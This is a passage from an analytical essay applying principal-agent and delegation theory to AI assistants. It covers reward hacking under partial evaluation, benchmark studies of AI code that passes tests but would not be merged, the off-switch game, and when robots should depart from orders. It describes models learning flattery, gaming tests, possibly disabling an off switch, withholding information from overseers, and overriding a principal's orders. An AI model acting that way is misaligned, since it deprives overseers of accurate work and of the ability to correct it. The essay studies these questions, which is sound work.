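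evaluated quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unevaluated quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the weight the principal gives the quality, and r is the reward the evaluation gives it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the agent's behavior follows the evaluation rather than whatever the agent has absorbed of the principal's own aims.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts less effort into the unevaluated qualities than the principal would choose, and that the principal ends up with less value. Evaluation raises the weight of the qualities it covers relative to the others, and with a fixed budget the extra effort has to come from somewhere. (The proof does need every quality to be worth some effort. If the principal would never have spent anything on the unevaluated quality, its neglect costs nothing.)

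Suppose replies have two qualities, speed and accuracy, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The owner weights them equally, and the total effort available is 1. The evaluation gives a reward of 1 for speed and ignores accuracy. The owner would split the effort evenly and get 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy. Square-root returns make effort proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent splits it 0.8 to 0.2. The value to the owner is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34, a loss of about 5%. With λ = 1, all the effort goes into speed, the value is 1 and the loss is about 29%.

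The 5% loss is surprisingly small, given that accuracy gets 20% of the effort instead of half. When effort has diminishing returns, a moderate misallocation does little harm, and the loss grows large only as the effort spent on one quality nears zero.

Wang and Huang aim for premises that no alignment researcher could deny, but their proof also relies on separability, meaning that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it and the principal's value is the sum of the values of the separate qualities. The size of the loss depends heavily on this assumption. In the second row of the next table, a quarter of the effort spent on speed also improves accuracy, perhaps because an assistant has to look up the order either way. In the third row, the value is the product of speed and accuracy, so neither is worth anything without the other.

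| How the two qualities combine | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, values add | 5% | 29% |
| A quarter of the effort on speed also counts for accuracy | 2% | 2% |
| Each is worthless without the other | 13% | 100% |

Wang and Huang say that the kind of overlap in the second row reduces the distortion without removing it. They are right, but overlap can remove nearly all of the distortion. The bottom row resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's shop that cannot survive without parcel tracing. Before worrying about an unmeasured quality, an owner would want to know whether work on the measured one tends to improve the unmeasured one too, and whether she can do without the unmeasured one.

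The model also has the evaluation cover qualities one at a time, whereas people usually judge work as a whole. The owner could give a whole reply a mark out of ten, and that one number could depend on every quality at once. If the mark reflected exactly what each reply was worth to her, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort just as she wanted. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to answer that a single score, however sophisticated the judge, gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost every quality uncontrolled. In Baker's model the measure is also a single number, and no surplus is lost when g points the same way as f.

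Overall scores are unreliable when the judge gives some quality the wrong weight. In Wang and Huang's example, raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one. Training on their ratings gives too much weight to pleasing them, so the model learns to flatter.

The paper uses the same weights to derive an index meant to predict, before an AI system goes into use, which qualities the system will neglect. The index is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's. A ratio below 1 is supposed to mean too little effort, even on a quality the evaluation covers, but the example above shows that this is wrong. If the reward for speed falls from 1 to 0.5, the agent's weights at λ = 0.5 are 0.75 on speed and 0.5 on the other quality, both below the owner's 1. Yet speed still takes 69% of the effort, well over the half she would choose, because the agent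 has to spend its whole budget on the two qualities. The ratios are therefore useful only when compared with each other.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as an agent gains tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can each pair of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The arithmetic is sound, but a falling share of covered qualities need not mean a growing loss, since most pairs of tools may hardly matter. Wang and Huang suggest testing this directly by giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities nobody evaluates, but they don't report running the test.

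### Objectives that omit something altogether

When λ is below 1, Wang and Huang's agent still gives some weight to the qualities outside its evaluation. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied an agent that gives no weight to what its objective omits. In their model, a principal values many attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

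"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the agent keeps improving its score until the world settles into a stable state, every attribute the objective left out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, and raise its score, so the world would not yet have settled. The proof requires a continuous objective that always rises with the attributes it includes, but it holds whatever weights the objective gives them.

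Whether this is a disaster depends on how far the unstated qualities can fall and on what the principal will accept in exchange for them. Suppose an assistant's speed and accuracy must add up to 10 points. An owner who values only their sum loses nothing, however much accuracy the assistant trades for speed. Another owner finds each extra point of speed worth half as much as the one before, and each lost point of accuracy twice as bad as the last. If accuracy can fall far enough, the total value to her will eventually drop below any given level.

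Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for this difference. It concerns the set of feasible states worth at least a given amount to the principal. If that set is closed and bounded for every amount, then optimizing any objective that omits an attribute can push value below any level, provided the floor for that attribute is low enough. If the set is unbounded for some amount, as it is for the first owner, harm is not guaranteed.

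Unstated expectations set a high minimum standard for how a task is done. An employee told only to be quick will still not lie to customers or swear at them, and an AI assistant that meets the same expectations under pressure protects its owner in the same way.

The paper also shows two ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the agent leave everything the objective doesn't mention as it found it. If the objective also ranks the remaining possibilities as the principal would with everything else fixed, a higher score cannot leave her worse off. This requires the agent to keep track of the whole state of the world, including matters nobody mentioned. The other is for the principal to revise the objective as work goes on, before the neglected attributes have fallen far. The owner might ask for speed on Monday, notice on Tuesday that the answers have become sloppy, and ask for accuracy. This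 works only if she checks often enough and can see what has slipped. If she combines the two remedies, letting the agent change two attributes at a time while the rest stay fixed, each round leaves her at least as well off as the last.

An almost correct objective does well in Baker's model, where an angle of 10 degrees still keeps 97% of the surplus. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a case where a slight error causes severe harm. An agent can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate step, but after each success it spends a long time back at the start. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once every 50 moves, an average of 2 per move. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for each move spent at the intermediate step, the agent gets more reward by staying there and never reaching the goal, even though the error is only a twentieth of the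 goal's value. Similarly, an assistant that received a little credit for every reply could keep asking customers questions instead of closing their cases. This problem depends on the agent being able to collect the small reward repeatedly, which a deadline or a cap on credit would prevent.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good place to look for such losses because a computer can check the stated task, which is to pass a program's tests, and the program's maintainers know what else they want from a change. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for AI programmers, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects and counts a problem as solved when the tests pass.

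For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to judge 296 changes written by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds it to the program.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged.

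The reasons varied. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, the kind of standards a request leaves unstated. Others broke something elsewhere in the program. Some did not fix the original problem even though the tests passed, so the model had not done the stated task either.

METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. However, the gap might have been wider if the maintainers had not overlooked missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. The problems were also small, and human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. METR had earlier reviewed much larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines, but that review covered only 18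 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the judges.

In Baker's terms, the gap shows that f and g point in different directions, but not that pursuing the tests made the code worse. If it had, maintainers should have accepted code less often from the models that passed more tests. METR found that acceptance rose over time along with test scores, though perhaps more slowly. The estimate was 9.6 points a year slower, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only the best models of their day. So f·g looks positive here. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest to harm, since acceptance rose a good deal but so did the number of changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. A cleaner experiment would train one model increasingly hard on the same tests and have maintainers review its code at each stage.

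Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* argues that many tests came from one particular human change and check for its details, so they reject other good solutions. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. He wants every coding leaderboard to publish the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

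Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to measure directly how well agents handle what a request leaves unstated. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks in the brief style of real requests, each with a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores according to how many of the weighted criteria it meets, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge half of the changes.

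One task asks for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but such a function is meant to let a later programmer redirect every warning by changing one place, and here that change would redirect only the first line. Other criteria require a solution to leave unrelated files alone, which is a modest version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule about not disturbing what the objective doesn't mention.

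The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, for example, the model should fix both. Models that had scored within about ten points of one another on version 1.1 spread out:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
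|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tasks in version 2.0 are harder in several ways, so the drop in scores between versions does not measure only how badly models handle unstated requirements.

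The table's rows for Kimi K3 and SWE-2 bear on the worry about optimisation. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on programming. The extra training added 5.8 points on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 6.2 points on the more demanding version 2.0. If it had improved test results while making everything else worse, the second gain should have been smaller. This is only one model, and Cognition also wrote the benchmark, but the result suggests that harder training on programming tasks can also improve the unstated part of the work.

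Models have improved at this since 2025. In METR's comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. The newer Fable 5 scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On the 100 hardest tasks, the best score rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October, though Cognition revised the benchmark in between.

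No one should expect 100% from a human programmer either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. When Cognition audited the tasks in version 2.0, it often found that the original human solutions had missed cases. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution now differs from the one the project merged.

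## How much discretion an agent should have

The maintainers in METR's study judged each change after a model had written it. A principal can also act beforehand by limiting the agent's choices. The shop owner could tell her assistant to refund half the price whenever a customer complains, or to refund whatever seems right, with or without a limit. Giving the assistant more discretion lets her benefit more from what it learns by reading each complaint, but also exposes her more to any fault in its judgement.

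### A fixed answer, a free hand and a cap

In *On The Theory of Delegation*, Bengt Holmstrom modeled the choice of how much discretion to give an agent mathematically. In his model, the principal cannot pay the agent for deciding well. She can only choose which decisions to permit, and the agent picks the permitted decision it likes best. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates his main example. The right decision, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent sees it. The principal wants θ and the agent wants θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what that side wanted, so an error of 0.2 counts four times as much as an error of 0.1.

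In the shop, θ is the share of the price that the owner would refund if she had read the complaint herself. An assistant with b = 0.1 gives every customer ten percentage points more than she would, adding a voucher when the total exceeds the full price.

If the owner fixes one refund for everybody, 50% is best, and the squared error averages 1/12. If she gives the assistant a free hand, every refund is off by b and the loss is b². Under a cap, the assistant pays what it likes until it reaches the limit, and pays the limit in all the worse cases. The cap works as a fixed instruction for those cases, so it should equal the average refund due in them. That puts it at 1 − b, where it affects every θ above 1 − 2b. Below that point the error is still b. Above it, the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little, and its square averages b²/3. For any bias up to 1/2, therefore:

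loss with the cap = (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

| Bias b | Loss with a fixed 50% | Loss with a free hand | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 90% | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0400 | 80% | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 70% | 0.0540 |

A free hand is better than the fixed refund until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. At a bias of 0.3, the narrow instruction to pay a fixed refund is slightly better than a free hand, but the cap is much better than either. The cap stays better than both until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is 50%, and the assistant wants to pay everyone at least that much, so everyone gets the same 50% refund.

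These figures also depend on how much the complaints vary. Suppose the shop sells only cheap mugs, and the right refund always lies between 40% and 60%. A fixed 50% then loses 0.0033 on average, a third of what an assistant with a bias of 0.1 would lose with a free hand, and no cap improves on it. In general, a narrow instruction beats a free hand when the bias is more than about 0.29 times the range of right answers. A narrow instruction can therefore suit routine work even when the agent's bias is small.

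Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, later characterised the best set of permitted decisions and showed that it is a single unbroken range, such as everything up to a cap, when the two sides' preferences are close enough. If the agent's preferred decision responds too little to the facts, however, the principal may do better to forbid the middle of the range. An assistant that drifts towards 50% whatever the complaint would then have to decide whether the customer deserved more or less.

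### Menus and budgets

Forbidding intermediate options can also control an agent's bias. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of American juries, which many people believe are too keen to reach a verdict. When the evidence of murder is unclear, jurors may be tempted to compromise on the lesser charge of manslaughter. Judges therefore instruct them to convict of manslaughter only if they agree that the defendant committed it.

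*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a menu of this kind works perfectly. Suppose kettles develop two equally common faults, and the right refund is 40% for one and 90% for the other. The assistant wants to pay 50% and 100%. If the owner permits only 40% and 90%, the assistant picks the nearer figure each time, and every refund is right. The best cap, 90%, still lets the assistant pay 50% when 40% is due, for an average loss of 0.005.

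To write that menu, the owner has to know which complaints to expect. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks what a principal should do if she doesn't know what to expect, and judges each rule by its worst case. The worst loss with a free hand is b². The worst loss with a fixed 50% refund is 1/4, which occurs when the customer deserved everything or nothing. Among rules that leave nothing to chance, none has a better worst case than a free hand until the bias reaches 1/2. This reverses the ranking in the table at b = 0.3, where the fixed refund was slightly better on average but has a worst case nearly three times as bad. By this test, an owner who doesn't know which complaints may come up has a reason to give the agent more discretion. The cap at 1 − b has the same worst case as a free hand and a better average, so it looks like the safer choice.

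He and colleagues found that rules involving chance can do better still. With b = 1/2, the owner could fix the refund at 25% with probability 1/3, and otherwise permit anything from 50% to 100%. This lowers the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. Their best rule always offers one default decision, forbids a band just above it, and may permit a higher range with randomly drawn limits. For modest biases the improvement is tiny (from 0.0400 to 0.0393 at b = 0.2), and few shopkeepers will set refund limits at random. But it is common to have a default and make much higher choices harder to get. They give the example of a dean who lets a department make standard salary offers and approves much higher ones only for exceptional candidates.

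All these rules apply to one refund at a time. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that if a principal links two decisions, some discretion stays useful however large the agent's bias is, whereas if she sets separate limits on them, nothing is worth delegating once the bias reaches 1/2.

The owner can limit the effect of the assistant's bias with a budget, for example by requiring ten refunds on identical kettles to average 50%. The assistant would like to give everyone more, but it can't, so the best it can do by its own standard is to give more to the customers who deserve more, which is also what the owner wants. The only remaining error is that these ten customers may deserve more or less than 50% on average. The loss falls to about 1/(12 × 10) = 0.0083 per refund, whatever the size of the bias, which is slightly less than the loss under the best cap when the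 bias is only 0.1. The budget works because the assistant is equally biased towards every customer. It would not stop an assistant from favouring customers who write politely.

Anesi and Seidmann prove that, for some biases, the principal does better with an agent who cannot tell certain cases apart. Take b = 0.2 and an assistant that can tell only whether a customer deserves more or less than half. The right refunds average 25% in the low group and 75% in the high group, so the assistant aims for 45% and 95%. If the owner permits only 25% and 75%, the assistant picks the right one for each group, and the loss is 1/48, or 0.021. With a fully informed assistant, the loss is 0.029 under the best cap. If offered only 25% and 75%, the fully informed assistant would pay 75% to everyone who deserved more than 30%, for a loss of 0.041, because it can identify the customers who deserve between 30%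 and 50% and prefers to give them the larger refund.

### A loyal agent that makes mistakes

Bias may be the wrong thing to worry about with an AI assistant that wants exactly what the owner wants but sometimes misreads a complaint. Suppose that with probability q its reading is exactly right, that otherwise the reading has nothing to do with the truth, and that the assistant cannot tell which has happened. If it reads the right refund as s, it should pay

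q × s + (1 − q) × 50%

An assistant that is right 80% of the time and reads 100% should therefore pay 90%. Its average loss is (1 − q²)/12, which is never more than the 1/12 lost by a fixed refund. With other kinds of error too, a loyal agent that knows how unreliable it is does no worse on average than a fixed refund, because it can always pay 50% and will pay something else only when it expects to do better.

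An overconfident assistant pays whatever it reads. Its loss is (1 − q)/6.

| Chance that the reading is right | Loss if the assistant allows for error | Loss if it trusts every reading | Loss with a fixed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 30% | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

Overconfidence hardly matters in a reliable assistant, but when an assistant is wrong more than half the time, overconfidence makes giving it discretion worse than using the fixed refund. So an agent's mistakes don't justify a narrow instruction without a further reason, such as bias or overconfidence.

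Predictability may be another reason to keep the refund fixed. The owner can plan her spending and publish the policy, and customers who compare refunds will find that she treated them alike. At 30% reliability, discretion saves only 0.0075 even if the assistant allows for its errors correctly, and these benefits could easily be worth more than that. They are probably not worth more than the 0.053 that discretion saves at 80%.

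Agents with a wrong picture of the world tend to expect too much. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, simulated small tasks in which the agent was wrong about what its actions would lead to, and it overestimated its returns. The principal did better than with a well-informed agent, promising more but paying out less. But she knew how the world worked and wrote the contract with the agent's mistake in mind. The shop owner seldom has that knowledge. She uses the assistant because she hasn't read the messages.

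### Formal and real authority

Residual control gives the owner the right to settle whatever her instruction left open, but she may not know enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Some are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. Each side can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because it benefits her on average. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal still has formal authority.

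Suppose the owner asks the student to find a new courier. The student packs the parcels, so he has his own favourite. Hers would be worth $100 a week to her, and his would be worth $90 to her on average. Research takes him effort, which is wasted if she overrules him. If the burden of research rises with the square of his effort, and he would research the question thoroughly when left alone, his chance of learning the answer equals the chance that she doesn't learn it. If neither learns it, she keeps her present courier and gains nothing.

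| Chance that the owner learns the answer | Chance that the student does | Average weekly gain to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $90 |
| 20% | 80% | $78 |
| 40% | 60% | $72 |
| 80% | 20% | $84 |
| 100% | 0% | $100 |

An owner who occasionally looks into the question does worse than one who never does, even before counting the time she spends on it. Promising not to interfere won't help much if the student expects her to break the promise once she knows more. The student has more reason to believe she won't interfere if she is too busy to look into the question. Aghion and Tirole also mention urgent deadlines and a reputation for leaving small matters alone.

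The principal can go further and give the agent the formal right to decide, which gives him more reason to learn but reduces her control. Aghion and Tirole expect her to do this with decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the agent, and to keep the ones she already understands well. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse his decision. Reversing it takes some effort, so she will do it only when the stakes are high. Ball and Gao (2024) found that a principal can also make a biased agent learn by leaving a gap in the permitted decisions, so that he does worse if he stays uninformed.

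Much of the argument about initiative doesn't apply to AI. The student slackens because research tires him, but an AI assistant will compare forty couriers whether or not the owner has already done so. Training could bring back some of the problem if reviewers regularly replaced a model's proposals with their own and the reward depended only on the final result, because careful research would then be rewarded no more than careless research. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer from Aghion and Tirole's model that a strategic AI system's behaviour may depend on what it believes people know, as well as on how often they have intervened before.

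Rubber-stamping carries over fully to AI agents, because it comes from the principal's ignorance rather than the agent's laziness. An owner who spends 30 seconds checking each of 400 replies needs three hours and twenty minutes. If she skims them, the assistant is deciding what to send, even if the settings require her approval. As assistants become more knowledgeable, owners will rubber-stamp their work more often, and doing so will more often be sensible.

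Aghion and Tirole's analysis of communication may matter more for AI than their analysis of effort. A subordinate sometimes has information that would help the principal investigate. If their aims are far apart, he may withhold it because she could use it to overrule him. Unlike a loyal assistant, an AI assistant whose goals differed from its owner's could have the same motive, and withholding information would make her checks weakest in the cases where she most needed them.

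### The value of asking first

The owner doesn't have to choose in advance between a narrow instruction and wide discretion if the assistant can check with her about doubtful cases. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when a machine gains by letting a person decide. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U. Its goal is to benefit her, but it is unsure what U is, whereas she knows. The robot can carry out the plan, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never worse than acting immediately or switching off.

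Suppose the assistant is considering apologising to fifty customers for a late delivery. The message might please them (+1) or alert people who hadn't noticed the delay (−2). The assistant estimates a 0.6 chance that it will please them.

acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

refraining: 0

asking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − cost of asking = 0.6 − cost of asking

The agent should ask unless the interruption's harm to the owner exceeds 0.6. If it could not ask, it would be right to do nothing, even though the plan was more likely to be good than bad.

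Asking the owner is less useful when the answer is unlikely to change what the assistant does. If the plan has a 99% chance of being good, acting yields 0.97 and asking yields 0.99, so even a brief interruption may not be worth the gain of 0.02. But if the bad result is worth −50, acting yields only 0.49, and asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption loses less than 0.5. An assistant that follows this arithmetic will ask the owner when there is a small chance of disaster and do ordinary work without asking.

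The owner may also answer wrongly. If she does so with probability m, she blocks some good plans and lets some bad ones through:

asking = 0.6 × (1 − m) − 0.8 × m − cost of asking = 0.6 − 1.4m − cost of asking

Ignoring the cost, asking is still worth 0.46 when m is 10%. Once m passes about 43%, the assistant does better to drop the plan without asking. An owner who approves half the requests at random is past that point, and asking her yields −0.1, so a request for approval protects her only if she reads it.

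Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which a person errs less often when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, she would block the good apology 27% of the time but let the bad one through only 12% of the time, and asking would be worth 0.34. They also give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Letting the toddler switch it off would be irresponsible, because the car can judge fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't.

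The same reasoning is dangerous in an overconfident agent. Suppose the assistant believes that the apology has a 95% chance of going well, when the correct figure is 60%, and knows that the owner errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 0.85 and asking 0.845, so it acts. The true values are −0.2 for acting and 0.46 for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no doubt about U should defer only to a person who never errs. Making the agent doubt more than the evidence warrants is a poor remedy, because it would defer more readily but accomplish less. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

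The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning about U from that source, and then deciding. The paper leaves that case to later work.

### When to depart from an order

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a person and a robot both aim at what the person values, but the robot has to learn what that is from her behaviour. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* what such a robot should do when an order looks mistaken. In their simulation, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has several features, such as cost and speed, and the person gives each feature a weight. Her orders usually reflect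 those weights, but she sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value.

If a robot always obeys a person, its results are exactly as good as her orders. A robot that instead infers how much she values different things from all her past orders can detect when a new one doesn't fit. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this second kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should always obey only if the person never errs. The more erratic her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from them, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

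The proof assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to replace a broken teapot and enclose a handwritten card, which is slower and more expensive than a refund. If the assistant considers only speed and cost, her order is worse than a refund however it weighs the two, so it concludes that she made a mistake and sends the refund. But she wanted the customer to feel looked after, and the assistant's model of her leaves that out.

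A few such errors can outweigh the benefit of catching real slips. If 10 orders in 100 are slips, and correcting each is worth 1, an assistant with a complete model of the person gains 10. If its model has a gap and it also "corrects" 20 good orders, losing 1 on each, it ends up 10 worse off than if it had obeyed. In the simulations, robots with missing features likewise obeyed too little and could do worse than obedient ones, while robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the machine too many features rather than too few, and having it err on the side of obedience until its model of the person is reliable.

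The robot can also detect when features are missing from its list. Maximum likelihood, one method of estimating the weights, picks the values that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using it should obey her first order unless no possible weights would make that order best. So the robot obeys everything for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and checks which orders it would have refused if each had been the first. If it would have refused many, its list is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

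*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) brings the two lines of work together. Here the person first communicates her preferences, and the machine uses them to estimate her values before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she is fully rational, the machine always defers. If she is fallible, it will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her values. The paper concludes that nobody should build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

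That condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the teapot case shows. The assistant could be unsure how the owner weighs speed against cost and still be certain that nothing else matters to her. It would not hesitate, because a refund is better under every weighting it considers. Unlike Milli and colleagues' robot, a shop assistant can query an order. It could ask, "A refund would be quicker and cheaper. Do you still want to send the replacement and the card?" The owner could answer in a few seconds, and her reply could reveal a concern that no number of past orders would have led the assistant to consider.

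## Reading an instruction by its purpose

The assistant can ask the owner whether she still wants to send the replacement teapot and the card, but it can't ask about everything, and it needs some idea of what she meant to decide what to ask. Lawyers and philosophers worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. Two of their best-known examples are requests that few people would find difficult.

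### Soup meat and a game of dice

In the 1830s the jurist Francis Lieber imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things the servant understands without being told. He should go as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat and isn't a present. He should buy the cuts the household normally uses for soup, get the best he can at a fair price, and go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing harmful to the meat on the way home, and remember that the meat is for the family, not for him.

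The housekeeper could have said all this, but Lieber thought it would not have helped, because each point would need explaining in turn, such as what price is fair and how far away a convenient stall can be. Numbers need interpreting too. An English court once decided that "a thousand" rabbits in a lease meant 1,200, because people in that area counted rabbits that way. Lieber concluded that a speaker eventually has to trust the listener's "common sense and good faith". These are separate qualities, since a servant with the common sense to work out how much change he owes could still lack the good faith to return it.

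In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone asking another person to show some children a game. The other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have been thinking of excluding dice when he made the request. The speaker's objection is correct, and he hasn't changed his mind, even if he had never thought about dice.

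Wittgenstein's example shows that a speaker may not have in mind a complete list of what an instruction means, although Lieber's could suggest that the housekeeper has one too long to say aloud. Even an agent that could read minds would therefore not always find the answer there. The objection to dice is correct because of what the speaker would have said if asked, and what people normally want when they leave their children with someone. Such evidence doesn't always settle the question. If the children had learned poker and played for matchsticks, their father might not know whether he would have ruled it out. Whatever he said then would be a new decision, which the agent could not have discovered beforehand.

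Unfair principals could also exploit Wittgenstein's point. If an instruction can have a meaning that was in no one's mind, a principal who dislikes a result can always say afterwards that she never meant it. Courts therefore need a test based on what the agent could have understood at the time.

### What an agent may take as permitted

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of American agency law that judges often consult. Under § 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both parts of this test depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free textbook chapter, reprints the section with examples.

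"Reasonably" also has a definition. If the agent knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning counts. For example, if the shop owner always says "regulars" when she means trade buyers, a student who knows this can't use the dictionary meaning instead. If the agent knows of no special meaning, it should read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty. The agent's idea of the objectives must also fit what the principal has said and what a reasonable person would infer from how the job came about.

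A driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. An auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things. A harder case is a family who own some land together and authorise one member to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber there. Presumably she could not settle it by giving him the land. That would end the dispute, but nobody would expect the family to lose its property over a quarrel with a tenant.

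Reading by purpose can also remove a permission that the words seem to give. A photographer tells a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands from what the photographer says that she may not make any other commitments. One magazine sends a cheque with a notice on the back that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. The manager was hired to endorse cheques, but the purpose was to get money into the bank, and on the wording of § 2.02 she probably has no authority to surrender the photographer's claims.

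Deborah DeMott, the scholar in charge of drafting the Restatement, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) why the principal's point of view matters so much. She distinguishes agents from people who look after another's affairs as substitutes, such as a trustee who manages property in the best interests of its beneficiaries. An agent is an extension of the principal, who remains in control and can send new instructions at any time. The agent must therefore interpret an instruction as the principal would wish at the moment of acting. If the shop owner asks for quick replies on Monday and mentions on Wednesday that she is worried about the complaints, the student should read Monday's instruction differently on Thursday. If she dies, the student's authority ends once he learns of it, even if he could still help her customers.

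Reading an instruction by its purpose is closer to following expressed intentions than to serving interests, two of the targets on Gabriel's list. An agent who thinks the owner should stop answering messages at midnight can tell her so, but has no authority to lock her out of her inbox.

### The parcel that must arrive by ten

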